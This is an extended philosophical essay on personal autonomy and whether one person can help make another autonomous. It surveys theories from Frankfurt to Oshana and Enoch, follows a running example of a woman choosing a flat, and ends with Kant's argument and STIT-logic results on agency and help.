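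Gary Watson raised the standard objection in 1975. If Sharon's wish to smoke is not fully hers until she endorses it with a second-order desire, we need to explain what makes the second-order desire hers. If she has to endorse that with a third-order desire, the third will need a fourth, and so on without end. If the second-order desire needs no endorsement, it is unclear why the first-order desire did. This *regress objection* also has a practical side, because years of domination can affect what someone wants to want as easily as what she wants. For example, Ana might sincerely wish she were more accommodating.

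Peeters traces how Frankfurt's answer changed. Frankfurt first said that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to one desire, which Watson thought arbitrary. Frankfurt then compared the decision to checking a sum. You could check it again, but if your results agree and you expect no conflict, you have good reason to stop. In 1992 he turned to *satisfaction*, the absence of any tendency to change one's condition. Since satisfaction is not a further desire, nobody has to endorse it.

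This ends the regress, but Peeters objects that satisfaction is too weak a condition and fits badly with Frankfurt's own picture of persons as active. People may have no tendency to change because they are exhausted, or because it has never occurred to them that they could. Frankfurt seems to allow for this in his lectures, where he says a person can accept her desires with approval or "in weary resignation". He has a reason not to require approval. As Christman points out in his encyclopedia entry, if identifying with a trait meant approving of it, people's faults would not be their own. But if Ana has wearily accepted that she is someone who lets others choose, her habit of ringing her brother is fully hers on Frankfurt's account.

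Critics often make this point with Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife, which Natalie Stoljar discusses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*. The wife buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job and tends not to form interests of her own. When she does, she counts them as less important than his. Andrea Westlund observes that the wife seems unambivalent about deferring to him, so Frankfurt would apparently have to call her autonomous.

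Gerald Dworkin proposed a theory similar to Frankfurt's, with an extra condition (Knutzen 2020, *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*). For Dworkin, autonomy is the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences, and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values. The person must also have *procedural independence*, which means her choice must not result from coercion, manipulation or anything similar. If a hypnotist gave Ana a perfectly harmonious set of desires, she could satisfy Frankfurt's condition but not Dworkin's.

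Dworkin's condition is no longer purely mental. Two people could have exactly the same thoughts and differ in autonomy because somebody manipulated only one of them. The condition also needs an account of manipulation, since teachers and friends influence how people reflect too, and nobody thinks all this influence undermines autonomy.

### How the desires arose

Christman's own theory gives the past a larger role. A person must be able to reflect competently, and she must also stand in the right relation to her desire's history. In his 1991 version, a desire is authentically hers if and only if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. In his 2009 version, it is hers if and only if she would not be *alienated* from it were she to reflect critically on how it came about. To be alienated from a desire is to judge it negatively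 or react to it with negative emotion.

This gives plausible results for Ana. Suppose she defers to her partner about housing because he used to go silent for days whenever she chose something he disliked. If she thought this through, she would probably be angry and want to be rid of the habit, so it fails the test. Her wish to live near her sister also comes from something she did not choose, her childhood, but thinking about that does not make her want to give it up. So she can own a value without having created or even examined it, as long as she could accept it after considering where it came from.

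Paul Benson objects to Christman's 1991 test with the case of an eighteen-year-old student who does well at college, has plenty of friends and leads an active life, but feels bad about herself because she does not have "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money trying to correct this. Benson argues that the norms about appearance are so deeply ingrained that she would not have resisted them even if she had watched herself acquiring them. She therefore passes the test, although many philosophers think she is clearly acting on values that are not her own.

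One reply is to require that the reflection itself be free of distorting influences. This would also help with the regress, because a higher-order judgement would get its authority from how the person reached it rather than from a still higher judgement. But then somebody has to say which influences distort. If growing up with sexist norms always counts as distorting, the theory loses one of its main attractions, its neutrality about what an autonomous person may value.

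Marilyn Friedman replies by accepting more of these cases as autonomous. She thinks a woman can autonomously stay even in an abusive relationship if, on reflection, she really cares about the religious or moral norms that keep her there. Friedman grants that people reflect less reliably under coercion. She also thinks autonomy comes in degrees, so this woman may reach the threshold for autonomy and still be less autonomous than someone who rejects norms that devalue it.

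Incompatibilists about free will hold that if events outside a person's control fully determine her motives, she does not govern herself at all, whether or not anyone manipulated her. This view threatens Ben's autonomy as much as Ana's, so it does not help explain what Ana in particular lost during her years of deferring.

### Being able to work out what to do

Other theories focus on how well a person can deal with her desires and situation, more than on whether those desires are her own. Bernard Berofsky equates autonomy with a set of competences, including the capacity to choose deliberatively, rationally and "objectively". On this view, a person needs no special act of identification, so the regress does not start in the same way, but she must still be able to think critically.

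Diana Meyers understands autonomy as a set of skills that let people discover what they are like, define who they want to be, and direct their lives accordingly. She thinks the authentic self emerges as people use these skills and need not exist fully formed beforehand. She separates *episodic* autonomy, which concerns particular situations, from *programmatic* autonomy, which concerns major questions such as whether to have children or pursue a career. Oppressive upbringing can damage programmatic autonomy while leaving episodic autonomy largely intact. Ana, for example, might compare leases shrewdly but never have asked herself whether she wants to live with anyone again.

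This is a hopeful theory for helpers, since people can practise skills. Meyers describes education programmes in communities that practise female genital cutting. One asked women to explore their feelings about their sexuality, and another asked them to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but came from a different culture. She values such programmes because they exercise introspection and imagination, and her theory leaves the women free to reach any conclusion. But someone might use excellent skills to serve norms that harm her, as Benson's student may. Meyers concedes that a smoothly functioning self can need "drastic overhaul", but she does not want to restrict what autonomous people can value, because that would impose outsiders' ideals on them.

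Knutzen thinks this kind of neutrality is a mistake. What he calls *formal* views place no restrictions on what an autonomous person may choose, and don't require attitudes such as self-respect or the ability to recognise genuine reasons. *Normative-capacity* views require a person to be able to recognise and respond to the norms that actually apply to her choices and attitudes. He offers three considerations as what he describes as a prima facie case for normative-capacity views.

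He first argues that an autonomous person is responsible for what she does, other things being equal, and that more autonomy brings more responsibility. We admire or look down on people for how they use their autonomy, and this seems to make sense only if they deserve credit for it. Susan Wolf's character JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant, grows up wholeheartedly sharing his father's values. Wolf argues that JoJo is neither free nor responsible, because his upbringing has destroyed his ability to tell right from wrong. If autonomy implies responsibility and Wolf is right, then JoJo is not autonomous, however completely he endorses what he does.

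Knutzen also objects that formal views treat facts and values differently for no good reason. If Ana takes a flat without knowing about the damp, most people would agree that her ignorance makes her choice less autonomous. But if she knows about the damp and cannot see that her own comfort matters, then on a formal view, this does not make her choice less autonomous. Finally, Knutzen objects that formal views cannot properly explain why a person's autonomy gives other people the reasons we normally think it does.

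Opponents reply that normative-capacity views confuse governing oneself with governing oneself well. The objection has some force, but these views require only the ability to appreciate the relevant reasons, and people with that ability can still choose badly. Knutzen compares a theory on which Adam and Eve are autonomous only while they leave the fruit alone with one on which they must be able to appreciate the reasons that bear on the choice, and can then eat the fruit autonomously.

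A harder objection to answer is that JoJo's actions may be his own even if he does not deserve blame for them. Benson gave up an early normative-capacity view partly to keep autonomy and responsibility separate. Knutzen accepts that they are distinct concepts but thinks they are closely connected. Normative-capacity views also require that there be genuine reasons for people to respond to, and Wolf's claim that there are objective moral reasons is controversial.

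If these views are right, a person's autonomy depends not only on her state of mind but also on whether her thinking responds to the reasons she actually has. She could be wrong about whether it does. Knutzen adds that a capacity may include being able to use one's competence on a particular occasion, so Ana might have the capacity at her sister's kitchen table and lose it while a letting agent waits for her signature.

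### Raz's three conditions

Joseph Raz gave a person's circumstances a much larger role in *The Morality of Freedom*. As Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, explains, Raz thought of autonomy first of all as an achievement. An autonomous person is part author of her own life, and the capacity for autonomy is valuable only because its exercise is. Raz counted under this capacity everything that an autonomous life requires, and he set three conditions:

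1. *Mental abilities.* She is rationally competent, can plan, and has some self-awareness.
2. *Adequate options.* She has a good enough range of things to choose from.
3. *Independence.* Other people do not coerce or manipulate her.

To be adequate, the options must include long-term ones, such as careers and friendships, as well as trivial ones, such as when to comb one's hair. They must be varied enough for her to use the capacities that people have an innate drive to use, such as those for movement and imagination. And the need to protect the life she already has must not dominate her choices. Raz's man in the pit lacks long-term options, and his Hounded Woman, who shares a desert island with a wild animal that hunts her, can think only about staying alive. Lesser threats can also make options inadequate. If someone threatens to break a pianist's fingers, the pianist's options are inadequate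 even if he could live perfectly well without the piano. Ana's options may also have been inadequate, if every disagreement with her partner put her home at risk.

Independence is a separate condition because manipulation can invade a person's autonomy without removing any of her options. Coercion often removes options, but Raz thought it could also insult a person by treating her as someone who does not govern herself. This is another reason to distinguish deliberate interference from a natural obstacle that removes the same options. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) concludes that Raz's account is deeply relational, perhaps more so than other readers have appreciated. The options also depend on other people. A person can design buildings by herself, but she needs a profession and its institutions to be an architect.

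Burra doubts whether independence is a single condition. He draws on Alan Wertheimer, who examined how the law treats coercion in contracts, marriage, confessions, plea bargains and criminal defences, and found that no one theory fits them all. Informal pressure might be enough to release someone from an agreement but not to excuse her for a crime, and moral principles explain the difference. Raz would not mind moral judgements entering into the concept, because he thought we have to derive concepts like freedom from a moral theory anyway. Still, Ben might need more than one standard. His enthusiasm for a flat could be too slight to excuse Ana for anything but strong enough to make him doubt that she chose the flat independently.

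Raz also held that autonomy has value only when people use it in pursuit of the good, a claim that *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* rejects as too strong. Other people can do a lot to help someone meet two of his three conditions for autonomy, but he denied that one person can make another autonomous.

### Other people's place in autonomy

*Relational* conceptions make autonomy depend on a person's relations with other people. In the *causal* version, other people affect whether she develops and keeps the abilities she needs to be autonomous. Hardly anyone would deny this, since most people learn to think for themselves through parents, teachers and friends. In the *constitutive* version, other people's conduct or her social position is part of what her autonomy is, as a landlord's agreement is part of being a tenant.

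Marina Oshana defends a strong constitutive view, on which an autonomous person must have actual power and authority over the choices that matter to the direction of her life, not just a feeling of being in charge. Medieval serfs lacked autonomy, however they felt about it, because the lord controlled the routine business of their lives. Oshana says the Deferential Wife is not autonomous "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she *is* subservient". A rationally competent prisoner who has just left jail is autonomous even if he longs to go back. On this view, Ana regained much of her autonomy on the day she left her partner, before she had changed her mind about anything. Her autonomy will depend more on whose name is on her next lease and who can take money out of her account than on how confident she feels.

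Benson's later work is about how a person regards herself. He describes an excitable, imaginative woman prone to emotional outbursts in public. Her husband, a doctor whom she trusts, treats this as mental instability, and medical opinion at the time supports him. She comes to believe she is incompetent. Her ability to reason is intact, and she does not resist this new view of herself because she reached it for reasons she accepts. Benson thinks she has lost the sense of her own worth that free agency requires. A person has this sense when she regards herself as competent to answer for her conduct, in light of demands she thinks others might appropriately make of her. Ana may lack it when she says "whichever one you think". She could have a preference but not believe it is worth defending.

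Stoljar classifies Benson's view as constitutively relational because the definition mentions other people. This may overstate their role. A person's sense of worth is an attitude *about* her standing with others, but she could presumably keep it even if nobody around her agreed, or lose it through an illness unrelated to anyone else. So the condition still seems to be in her mind. Carolyn McLeod's version is less purely mental, because she requires a person's trust in herself to be *justified*, which depends partly on how competent she really is.

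Anderson and Honneth (2009), in *Autonomy, Vulnerability, Recognition, and Justice*, connect attitudes like these to how other people treat the person. They hold that being able to reflect is of little use to someone who cannot trust her own feelings, respect herself as an equal or believe that her projects are worthwhile. People acquire and keep these attitudes largely through recognition. Love and friendship support self-trust, equal rights support self-respect, and a community that values what a person does supports self-esteem. As an example of what happens without recognition, McLeod describes a woman who was in turmoil after miscarrying at six weeks. People around her showed little sympathy for her grief, and she came to doubt that she could put her feelings into words. The claim that these attitudes depend on recognition is at least a causal one, and it is plausible.

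Recognition also matters for how helpers behave. Christman (2022), in *Autonomy, Respect, and Joint Deliberation*, argues that the person showing respect for someone's autonomy often directly affects whether she is autonomous, though writers on the subject usually assume otherwise. A traumatised client's relationship with her therapist, for example, is a crucial part of how she becomes self-governing again, so the therapist cannot simply find out whether she is autonomous and then decide how far to defer to her. Christman still thinks it would be wrong for a helper to impose his own idea of a decent life, but he concludes that we have to rethink the usual duty to stay neutral about the client's values. If Ben writes down "whichever one you think" as Ana's decision and acts on it, he may confirm her belief that her opinion does not count. If he asks which flat she would be sorry to lose, and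 takes the answer seriously, he may help create the authority he is supposed to respect.

### People who accept subordinate lives

The most serious objection to the stronger relational views is that they seem to rule out autonomy for people who have chosen, or at least accepted, a subordinate position. Uma Narayan describes a community of Sufi Pirzadi women in India who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They know this limits their education and movement and makes them dependent on men, but they also value the modesty and the social standing it brings them. Narayan warns against treating such women as dupes. She thinks we should regard a choice as autonomous if the person is a normal adult with no serious cognitive or emotional impairment and nobody has literally coerced her.

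Telling a thoughtful woman that her society keeps her from being autonomous can seem disrespectful, and it may encourage outsiders to interfere for her own good. Christman adds that Oshana's theory contains a hidden egalitarian ideal, since it seems to make autonomy impossible under any non-egalitarian political arrangement. Meyers points out that some people flourish by defying oppressive norms, and it would be odd to deny that they govern themselves.

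Oshana can answer part of this. Her theory does not disqualify anyone for what they value, as the case of the prisoner shows. It is also about a person's life as a whole, so even a slave could make some autonomous choices. A rebel might resist entirely for her own reasons while the regime controls where she can work and travel. Feinberg's distinction between the right to govern oneself and the actual condition of self-government helps with the worry about disrespect. Saying that a woman lacks the condition does not take away her right to decide for herself, and it may be a criticism of the people who hold power over her. This seems a good reply in principle, but people who want to interfere may not keep the right and the condition apart in practice.

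Westlund tries to avoid the problem with a condition that does not depend on social position. She thinks an autonomous person has to be disposed to answer for her commitments when others challenge them. If two fundamentalist women both accept subordination but only one is prepared to respond to criticism, Westlund counts only that one as autonomous, even if she remains unconvinced by the criticism. The Deferential Wife would almost certainly fail, because any reasons she gave would be her husband's. Stoljar objects that Westlund's condition is too easy to satisfy, since people who have fully absorbed an oppressive ideology are often confident and articulate in defending it.

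More examples may not settle this. Khader (2020) notes that feminists disagree about a woman who, on reflection, believes that wives should submit. Some conclude that traditional lives can be autonomous, others that any theory that counts her as autonomous must be wrong. Catriona Mackenzie suggests that the theories describe different dimensions of autonomy: having opportunities, having skills and regarding oneself as entitled to decide. This reduces the conflict but leaves open whether someone who does well on only one dimension is autonomous.

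### Having the say and living by one's commitments

In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, David Enoch (2020) uses a simpler division, between two values that are both called autonomy. *Sovereignty* is having the say over one's own life, and *non-alienation* is living in line with one's deep commitments. He explains the moral importance of consent in terms of the value of autonomy. The same pair appears in the title of his later paper, *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics* (Enoch, 2022).

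Sovereignty and non-alienation usually go together, but a person can have one without the other. Suppose a landlord wants an answer by five o'clock and Ana's phone is off. Ben accepts a flat for her near her sister, with morning light, exactly what she would have chosen. Her home fits her commitments, but she did not have the say. Enoch holds that *hypothetical* consent, the fact that someone would have agreed, can answer a concern about non-alienation but never one about sovereignty. Suppose instead that Ana chooses for herself and takes the first flat she sees, miles from her sister, because she cannot face looking at another. She had the say, but the life she arranged suits her badly.

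This division makes some of the earlier disagreements less puzzling. Oshana is mostly concerned with something like sovereignty, and Frankfurt with something like non-alienation. A Pirzadi woman could have rather little sovereignty but a great deal of non-alienation. Even after Ben has settled on personal autonomy over a whole life, "more autonomous" may be ambiguous, because he could increase one of these values while reducing the other.

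### Where the conditions lie

The table sets out the main conditions. Several of them overlap, and most theories combine more than one.

| Condition | Where it lies | What another person could do | Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| She accepts the desires that move her | Present mind | Give her time and occasion to reflect; nobody can accept them for her | Could pass merely by being resigned to deferring |
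| She would not be alienated from a desire if she considered its origin | Past, plus how she would react to it | Help her understand what happened; nobody can change it | Her deferring probably fails, and her wish to be near her sister passes |
| She can discover, define and direct herself | Present mind, built up over time | Teach, and let her practise | Better at comparing flats than at planning her life |
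| She can recognise and respond to genuine reasons | Fit between her mind and the reasons she has | Inform her, and remove pressures that stop her thinking | May not see that her own comfort counts |
| She has adequate options | Circumstances and institutions | Supply them directly | Depends on landlords, wages and deposits |
| Nobody coerces or manipulates her | Social relations | Refrain, and restrain others | Free of her partner, but open to pressure from her brother, her friend or Ben |
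| She has actual power over important parts of her life | Social relations and law | Hand over control, or change the rules | Needs her own lease and bank account |
| She regards herself as fit to answer for her choices | Present mind, though it concerns other people | Ask for her view and take it seriously | Doubtful, if she keeps saying "whichever one you think" |
| She trusts and respects herself | Present mind, with support from others' recognition | Give recognition, and stop belittling her | Her sister may help more than Ben can |
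| She has the say | Her own decisions and other people's deference to them | Leave the decision with her | Lost if Ben accepts a flat while her phone is off |
| Her life fits her deep commitments | Fit between her mind and her life | Learn what she cares about, and help to arrange it | Depends on work, her sister and what else turns out to matter to her |

On all of these theories, a person's autonomy depends to some extent on her mental states. Even Oshana requires rational competence. But to rule out help, the premise would have to be the stronger claim that autonomy depends on her mental states *alone*.

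Frankfurt's theory fully supports the strong premise, and Meyers's and Benson's come fairly close, although other people can greatly affect whether their conditions are met. Anderson and Honneth also give a central place to a person's attitudes, but add that she can hardly keep them without other people. On Dworkin's and Christman's theories, Ana could not settle whether she is autonomous just by examining her present thoughts, because her autonomy also depends on who has influenced her and how. On Knutzen's, it depends on what she has reason to do. Only the first of Raz's three conditions is mental. On Enoch's division, non-alienation requires that her commitments match her life, and sovereignty requires that other people let her decisions stand. Oshana's theory is the furthest from the premise, since someone could take away most of Ana's autonomy, or give it back, without changing anything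 she thinks or wants.

Whether other people can partly constitute a person's autonomy depends on which theory is right. If Ana's brother has been managing her money and gives her back control of her account, then on Oshana's view he restores part of what her autonomy consists in, while on Frankfurt's he only changes her circumstances. The strong premise is therefore most secure on Frankfurt's theory, which also has the greatest trouble explaining what is wrong with the Deferential Wife.

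## Can one person make another autonomous?

Raz's denial that one person can make another autonomous has an obvious appeal. If Ben made Ana run her own life, it seems that Ben would be the one running it. The worry is that whatever he produced, however skilled he was, would fail to be autonomy simply because he had produced it. This differs from John Locke's objection to using force to instil religious belief, which was that force cannot reach the mind.

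This may not follow. Suppose Ana forgot her sister's birthday. Ben cannot apologise for her, because if he rings the sister to say that Ana is sorry, Ana still hasn't apologised. But he can tell Ana that her sister was hurt. If Ana then rings and apologises, the apology is entirely hers, even though she would not have made it without him. So something that only Ana can do may still be partly caused by what Ben did. The question is whether the same could be true of her autonomy.

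### Kant's contradiction

Kant seems to say that it could not. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he holds that everyone has a duty to adopt two ends, their own perfection and other people's happiness, and that these "cannot be interchanged". Nobody has a duty to pursue their own happiness because everyone wants it anyway. Kant excludes other people's perfection for a different reason, in a passage discussed by Baron and Fahmy, in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*. He thinks it contradictory to give myself a duty to do "something that only the other himself can do". The argument seems to have four steps:

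1. A person's perfection, as a person, consists in being able to set her ends by her own concepts of duty.
2. Only she can do this.
3. Nobody can have a duty to do what only someone else can do.
4. So nobody can have a duty to make another person's perfection his end.

The conclusion concerns only moral perfection, and Ana's choice between two flats usually has little to do with duty. It also denies only that Ben has a *duty* to perfect her, so he may still be able to help. But one can easily adapt the argument to personal autonomy by replacing "concepts of duty" with "values", so it matters whether the steps are sound.

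Step 3 looks safe, but the argument shifts from an ability in step 1 to an act in step 2. Only Ana can set her ends, but having the ability to set them is not an act, and her parents and teachers may have contributed a great deal to it. We could fix this mismatch by reading step 1 as the claim that perfection consists in actually setting one's ends in the right way. Step 2 is then hard to deny. But step 4 still doesn't follow, because promoting a result is different from performing the act it consists in. Only a runner can finish her marathon, but her coach can make it his end that she finishes, and if she is paying him he may well have a duty to promote it.

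The argument would also imply that Ben cannot promote Ana's happiness, which Kant thinks he has a duty to do. Kant at one point describes happiness as satisfaction with one's state, so long as one is sure it will last, and only Ana can be satisfied with her state. Kant might reply that satisfaction happens to Ana, whereas setting an end is something she does. This difference is real, and it explains why Ben cannot set her ends for her, but it doesn't explain why he could not contribute to her setting them.

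Kant seems to assume that people affect how others choose. He thinks that other people's happiness includes their moral well-being, and that we have a negative duty to promote this. We must avoid doing anything that, given human nature, could tempt someone into an act that would later trouble her conscience. For example, if Ana is afraid that a landlord will reject her, Ben should not offer her a reference from an invented employer. This duty would be pointless if Ben's conduct made no difference to whether Ana followed her own concepts of duty. And if he can make her more likely to act against them, he can presumably make her less likely to do so too, at least by not offering the false reference.

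Children raise a similar difficulty. Kant says that I cannot benefit people by following my own idea of happiness instead of theirs, "except to young children and the insane". This exception is about happiness, so it doesn't directly affect his argument about perfection. But Baron and Fahmy point out that one important way to promote children's happiness is to help them become adults who can set and pursue their own ends. A parent may have to further ends that a child does not yet care about, such as being able to have a satisfying career. They add that a good parent shapes a child's character in ways that would be disrespectful to an adult. Kant's argument about perfection applies to children too, since nobody else can set a child's ends by the child's own concepts of duty. If it showed that other people cannot help someone develop the ability to set ends, much of moral upbringing would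 be futile.

Baron and Fahmy propose a more modest reading. They suggest that "self-perfection" would be a better name for the end Kant has in mind. He presumably means only that the person herself must "initiate the process and take charge". Friends can still help her, but only by helping her attain her own ends.

This reading fits well with Kant's account of beneficence, because he also describes the duty of love as a duty to make other people's ends one's own, provided they are not immoral. Suppose Ana has decided to stop deferring to people, and asks Ben to point it out whenever she says "whichever one you think". Her independence is now one of her ends, so Ben can help her with it as he might help her learn to drive. If she has no such aim and he starts setting her small tests of assertiveness, he is carrying out his own plan for her character.

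Ana plausibly has to take charge of the process, but it is less clear that she has to initiate it. People often begin to change because someone else suggested it, and Ana's sister may have been the first to say that a grown woman needn't ask permission to buy a coat. What Ana then did with the remark, and whether she could have ignored it, seem to matter more than who suggested the change.

### Raz on living an autonomous life and having what it takes

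Raz bases his version of the claim on a distinction between autonomy, which he treats as an achievement, and the conditions that make it possible: mental abilities, options and independence. Other people can help to secure these conditions, but if an autonomous person is part author of her own life, she has to do her part in shaping it herself.

Burra draws a contrast that shows why the distinction matters. Some theorists think a person's autonomy consists in her rights. For them, it matters morally that the conditions for an autonomous life were in place, not that she used them. On this view, anyone who secured all these conditions for Ana would have given her all the autonomy one could want for her. But for Raz, Ana could have all of them and still drift through the next thirty years without achieving an autonomous life.

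Another part of Raz's theory may help explain why nobody could do this for her. According to *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy*, Raz thought that people create some of their own reasons and values as they create their lives, though he was not clear enough about what kind of reason-giving this involves. Suppose Ana commits herself to training as a bookkeeper. This gives her a new reason to turn down a flat that is too far from the college. If Ben had enrolled her and paid the fees, but she had not taken up the course as her own project, he would have given her at most a reason not to waste his money.

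As Burra explains, Raz thought that people have duties to protect and promote the conditions of autonomy, and that these duties go well beyond the traditional duty not to interfere. They include helping others to develop the inner abilities they need and helping to provide them with adequate options. A passer-by who sees Raz's man in the pit and merely refrains from threatening him respects his independence but leaves him without adequate options. If she throws him a rope, she restores the only condition of autonomy he lacked, assuming that his mind is sound and nobody is manipulating him.

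So the passer-by has made the man autonomous in one sense, because he now has the capacity for autonomy in Raz's broad sense. But she cannot make the life he goes on to lead his own. "Making someone autonomous" can mean either, and Raz's denial that this is possible is plausible only for the second meaning.

One helper often can't supply even the capacity. Ben can persuade a landlord, but he can't create a profession for Ana to enter.

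Kauppinen, in *The Social Dimension of Autonomy*, describes how a helper might supply the conditions and still fall short. He thinks the goods a person needs to live autonomously are available to her only if the rules governing them reflect her reasons, she has the opportunity to make sure that they do, and she accepts that they do. Suppose Ben's office has an excellent policy on temporary accommodation because its manager happens to be kind. The policy suits Ana perfectly, but she has what she needs by luck, since a new manager could scrap it tomorrow and she would have no way to object. To fix this, the office would have to give her and the other clients some say over the policy, which they would then have to use.

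### A proof about simultaneous choices

A more rigorous argument that Ben cannot do Ana's part comes from STIT ("seeing to it that"), a family of logics that philosophers use to study what it is for a person to be responsible for a result. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard, 2007) sets out the version relevant here.

At any moment, the world could go on in many different ways, and the theory calls each complete way a *history*. A person's available choices sort these histories into groups. By choosing, she rules out every group but one, and which history in that group comes about depends on other people and on chance. The theory also assumes that choices made at the same moment are *independent*. Whatever Ana chooses and whatever Ben chooses, there is some history in which they both make those choices. Three definitions follow:

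- A result is *settled* if it is true in every history that is still possible.
- A person *ensures* a result if it is true in every history compatible with what she is now choosing.
- She *deliberatively ensures* it if she ensures it and it is not settled.

The last definition excludes trivial cases. Ana ensures that seven is a prime number, whatever she does, but she does not deliberatively ensure it.

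Suppose that Ana can either rent a flat for herself or not, and that at the same moment Ben can either reserve a room for her or not. The table shows whether she will have somewhere to live next month in each case.

| | Ana rents a flat | Ana does not rent a flat |
|---|---|---|
| **Ben reserves a room** | Housed | Housed |
| **Ben reserves nothing** | Housed | Not housed |

If Ben reserves a room, he ensures that Ana is housed, because she is housed in both boxes in his row. If Ana rents a flat, she ensures it as well, because she is housed in both boxes in her column. But by reserving a room, Ben does not ensure that *Ana ensures* that she is housed. She might still rent nothing, which would put them in the top right box. She is housed there only because of him, since her choice is also compatible with the bottom right box, where she is homeless.

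For Ben to succeed, that last box would have to say "housed" too. But then every box would say it, and Ana's being housed would be settled whatever either of them did. The same reasoning works for any result:

1. Suppose that by choosing the top row, Ben ensures that Ana ensures the result.
2. By independence, both boxes in the top row are possible. So Ana must ensure the result in each of them.
3. In the top left box, she has chosen the left column. Her choice does not determine Ben's, so she ensures the result only if it is true in both boxes of that column.
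4. In the top right box, she has chosen the right column, so the result must be true in both boxes of that column as well.
5. The result is therefore true in all four boxes, which means it is settled.

Conversely, anything settled is something that Ben trivially ensures that Ana ensures. If we write [Ben] for "Ben ensures that" and □ for "it is settled that", then for any statement φ:

[Ben][Ana]φ ↔ □φ

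The proof requires only that every row meets every column, so it also works for larger grids. For convenience, Balbiani and colleagues use the equivalence to drop the symbol for "settled" whenever there are at least two agents, which simplifies their axioms and helps them work out how hard it is to decide whether a formula can be true.

The result is stronger if we require that Ana make a real difference. Suppose Ben deliberatively ensures that Ana deliberatively ensures φ. Then he ensures that she ensures φ, so φ is settled. But by definition, she can deliberatively ensure φ only if it is *not* settled, so what we supposed is impossible. When two people choose independently and at the same time, then, neither can deliberatively ensure that the other deliberatively ensures anything.

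This may be the best argument for the claim that autonomy cannot come from someone else. It is also more general than it looks, because "ensuring" in this sense is a very weak form of agency. Someone who signs a lease because her partner threatens her still deliberatively ensures that she signs, as long as she could have refused. If Ben cannot guarantee that Ana does something even in this weak sense, he cannot guarantee that she does it for her own reasons, which requires more.

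But this argument depends on the assumption of independence, which Brian Chellas's original operator, from which this one descends, did not include. Suppose that when Ben chose the top row, Ana could not choose the right column, because he was holding her hand and moving the pen. Then he could ensure that she "ensures" the result even if it was not settled beforehand. But he would do this by taking away her choice, so the exception is of little use to a helper.

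### Acting earlier

The proof covers only choices made at the same moment, but most help comes before the act it helps with. Balbiani and colleagues leave out the part of the logic that deals with time, and in their models each person's choices belong to a particular moment.

Suppose that on Monday Ben can persuade a landlord to accept Ana without a guarantor. If he does, she will be able to sign or decline the lease on Tuesday; otherwise she won't be able to sign it. This is compatible with independence, which means only that Ben's choices on Tuesday cannot remove Ana's choices on Tuesday. His choice on Monday can still affect which choices she will have. So Ben can make a real difference to her agency by acting earlier, and so could her former partner, who may have spent years arranging matters so that she had nothing to decide when a decision came up.

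Ben can even ensure that Ana will decide. If she has the choice on Tuesday, she will settle the matter one way or the other, since letting the offer lapse also settles it. Without Ben's work on Monday, she would have settled nothing.

Ben has not ensured *what* she will decide. If she is able to decline on Tuesday, Ben could do exactly the same things on Monday and she could still decline. If he had arranged that she could not decline, her signing would already be settled by Tuesday and she would not be deliberatively ensuring it. Nor has he ensured *how* she will decide. As long as she could still fail to decide by her own values, nothing he did beforehand guaranteed that she would decide by them.

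But help usually makes an outcome more likely without guaranteeing it. Smoke alarms save lives even though some people sleep through them. Suppose that 30 out of 100 people in Ana's position would choose a flat for their own reasons without help, and that 60 would if an adviser first went through the leases with them and kept his preferences to himself. The adviser doubles the chance that someone in Ana's position will choose for her own reasons, and the choice is no less her own. Balbiani and colleagues' version of STIT does not include probabilities, so the impossibility result doesn't apply to this kind of influence.

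Someone might object that the more reliably Ben's help works, the less the result belongs to Ana. This objection seems strongest when Ben makes one outcome more likely by bypassing her judgement. If 99 of his 100 clients took the flat he favoured, we would certainly wonder whose choices they were. The objection is much weaker when Ben makes it more likely that Ana will use her judgement, since he could help 99 clients choose for their own reasons without favouring any particular flat.

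### Standing ready

One person can also help another while the other is acting. The central example in Bottazzi and Troquard's *On Help and Interpersonal Control* is a father whose one-year-old son is learning to eat with a spoon. The father watches throughout the meal, and whenever the boy tries to get food into his mouth and misses, the father puts it in.

Bottazzi and Troquard do not use STIT for this. They use a related logic with one operator for bringing something about, E, and another for trying to bring it about, A. In their definition, Ben successfully helps Ana to bring about φ when the following is true:

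E_Ben(A_Ana φ → φ) ∧ A_Ana φ

That is, Ben brings it about that *if* Ana tries to bring about φ, then φ is the case, and Ana does try. Ben controls the conditional but not whether Ana tries, and he may never have to do anything. If Ana is struggling with her front door and Ben is ready with the spare key, he is helping her on this account even if she opens it herself.

They contrast this with *strong* control, in which Ben brings it about that Ana brings about φ. Their logic allows this, so the impossibility result comes from STIT's assumptions and does not hold in every logic of agency. But some authors add the legal maxim that whoever acts through another person acts himself. By this maxim, if Ben brings it about that Ana signs the lease, he brings about the signing too. This is close to the original fear that Ben would be running Ana's life. Standing ready avoids this problem because the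 attempt comes from Ana.

People do not always use control of a conditional to help others. Bottazzi and Troquard describe a driver who speeds up slightly whenever the car beside him tries to move into his lane. He has the same kind of control as the father, but uses it to make sure the attempt fails. Ana's partner may have treated her choices in much the same way.

For Ben, standing ready might mean being prepared to ask for more time if the landlord hurries Ana, or to explain a clause if she gets stuck on it. Bottazzi and Troquard also show that, in their logic, help can succeed even when neither the helper nor the recipient brings about the result alone. If the landlord agrees to a repair after Ana has written to him and Ben has rung, there may be no good answer as to which of them got it done.

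But the model works less well when the aim is autonomy itself. The father can always step in because the result he guarantees is that food gets into the boy's mouth. He could not make it true that the boy *feeds himself* by moving the spoon for him. Likewise, if Ana tries to make up her own mind and fails, Ben cannot fix that by deciding for her. At most he can deal with whatever got in her way, such as the deadline, the confusing clause or her brother's phone calls, and leave her to try again. How much he can guarantee therefore depends on why she might fail. If trying to decide for herself already counted as deciding, he would have nothing left to guarantee. Bottazzi and Troquard prove a related point about what they call *faked* assistance. No helper can bring it about that, if the recipient succeeds, the result comes about, because that is true anyway.

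The model also applies only once the recipient makes an attempt. If Ana says "whichever one you think", she has made no attempt for Ben to support, even though this is when she needs help most.

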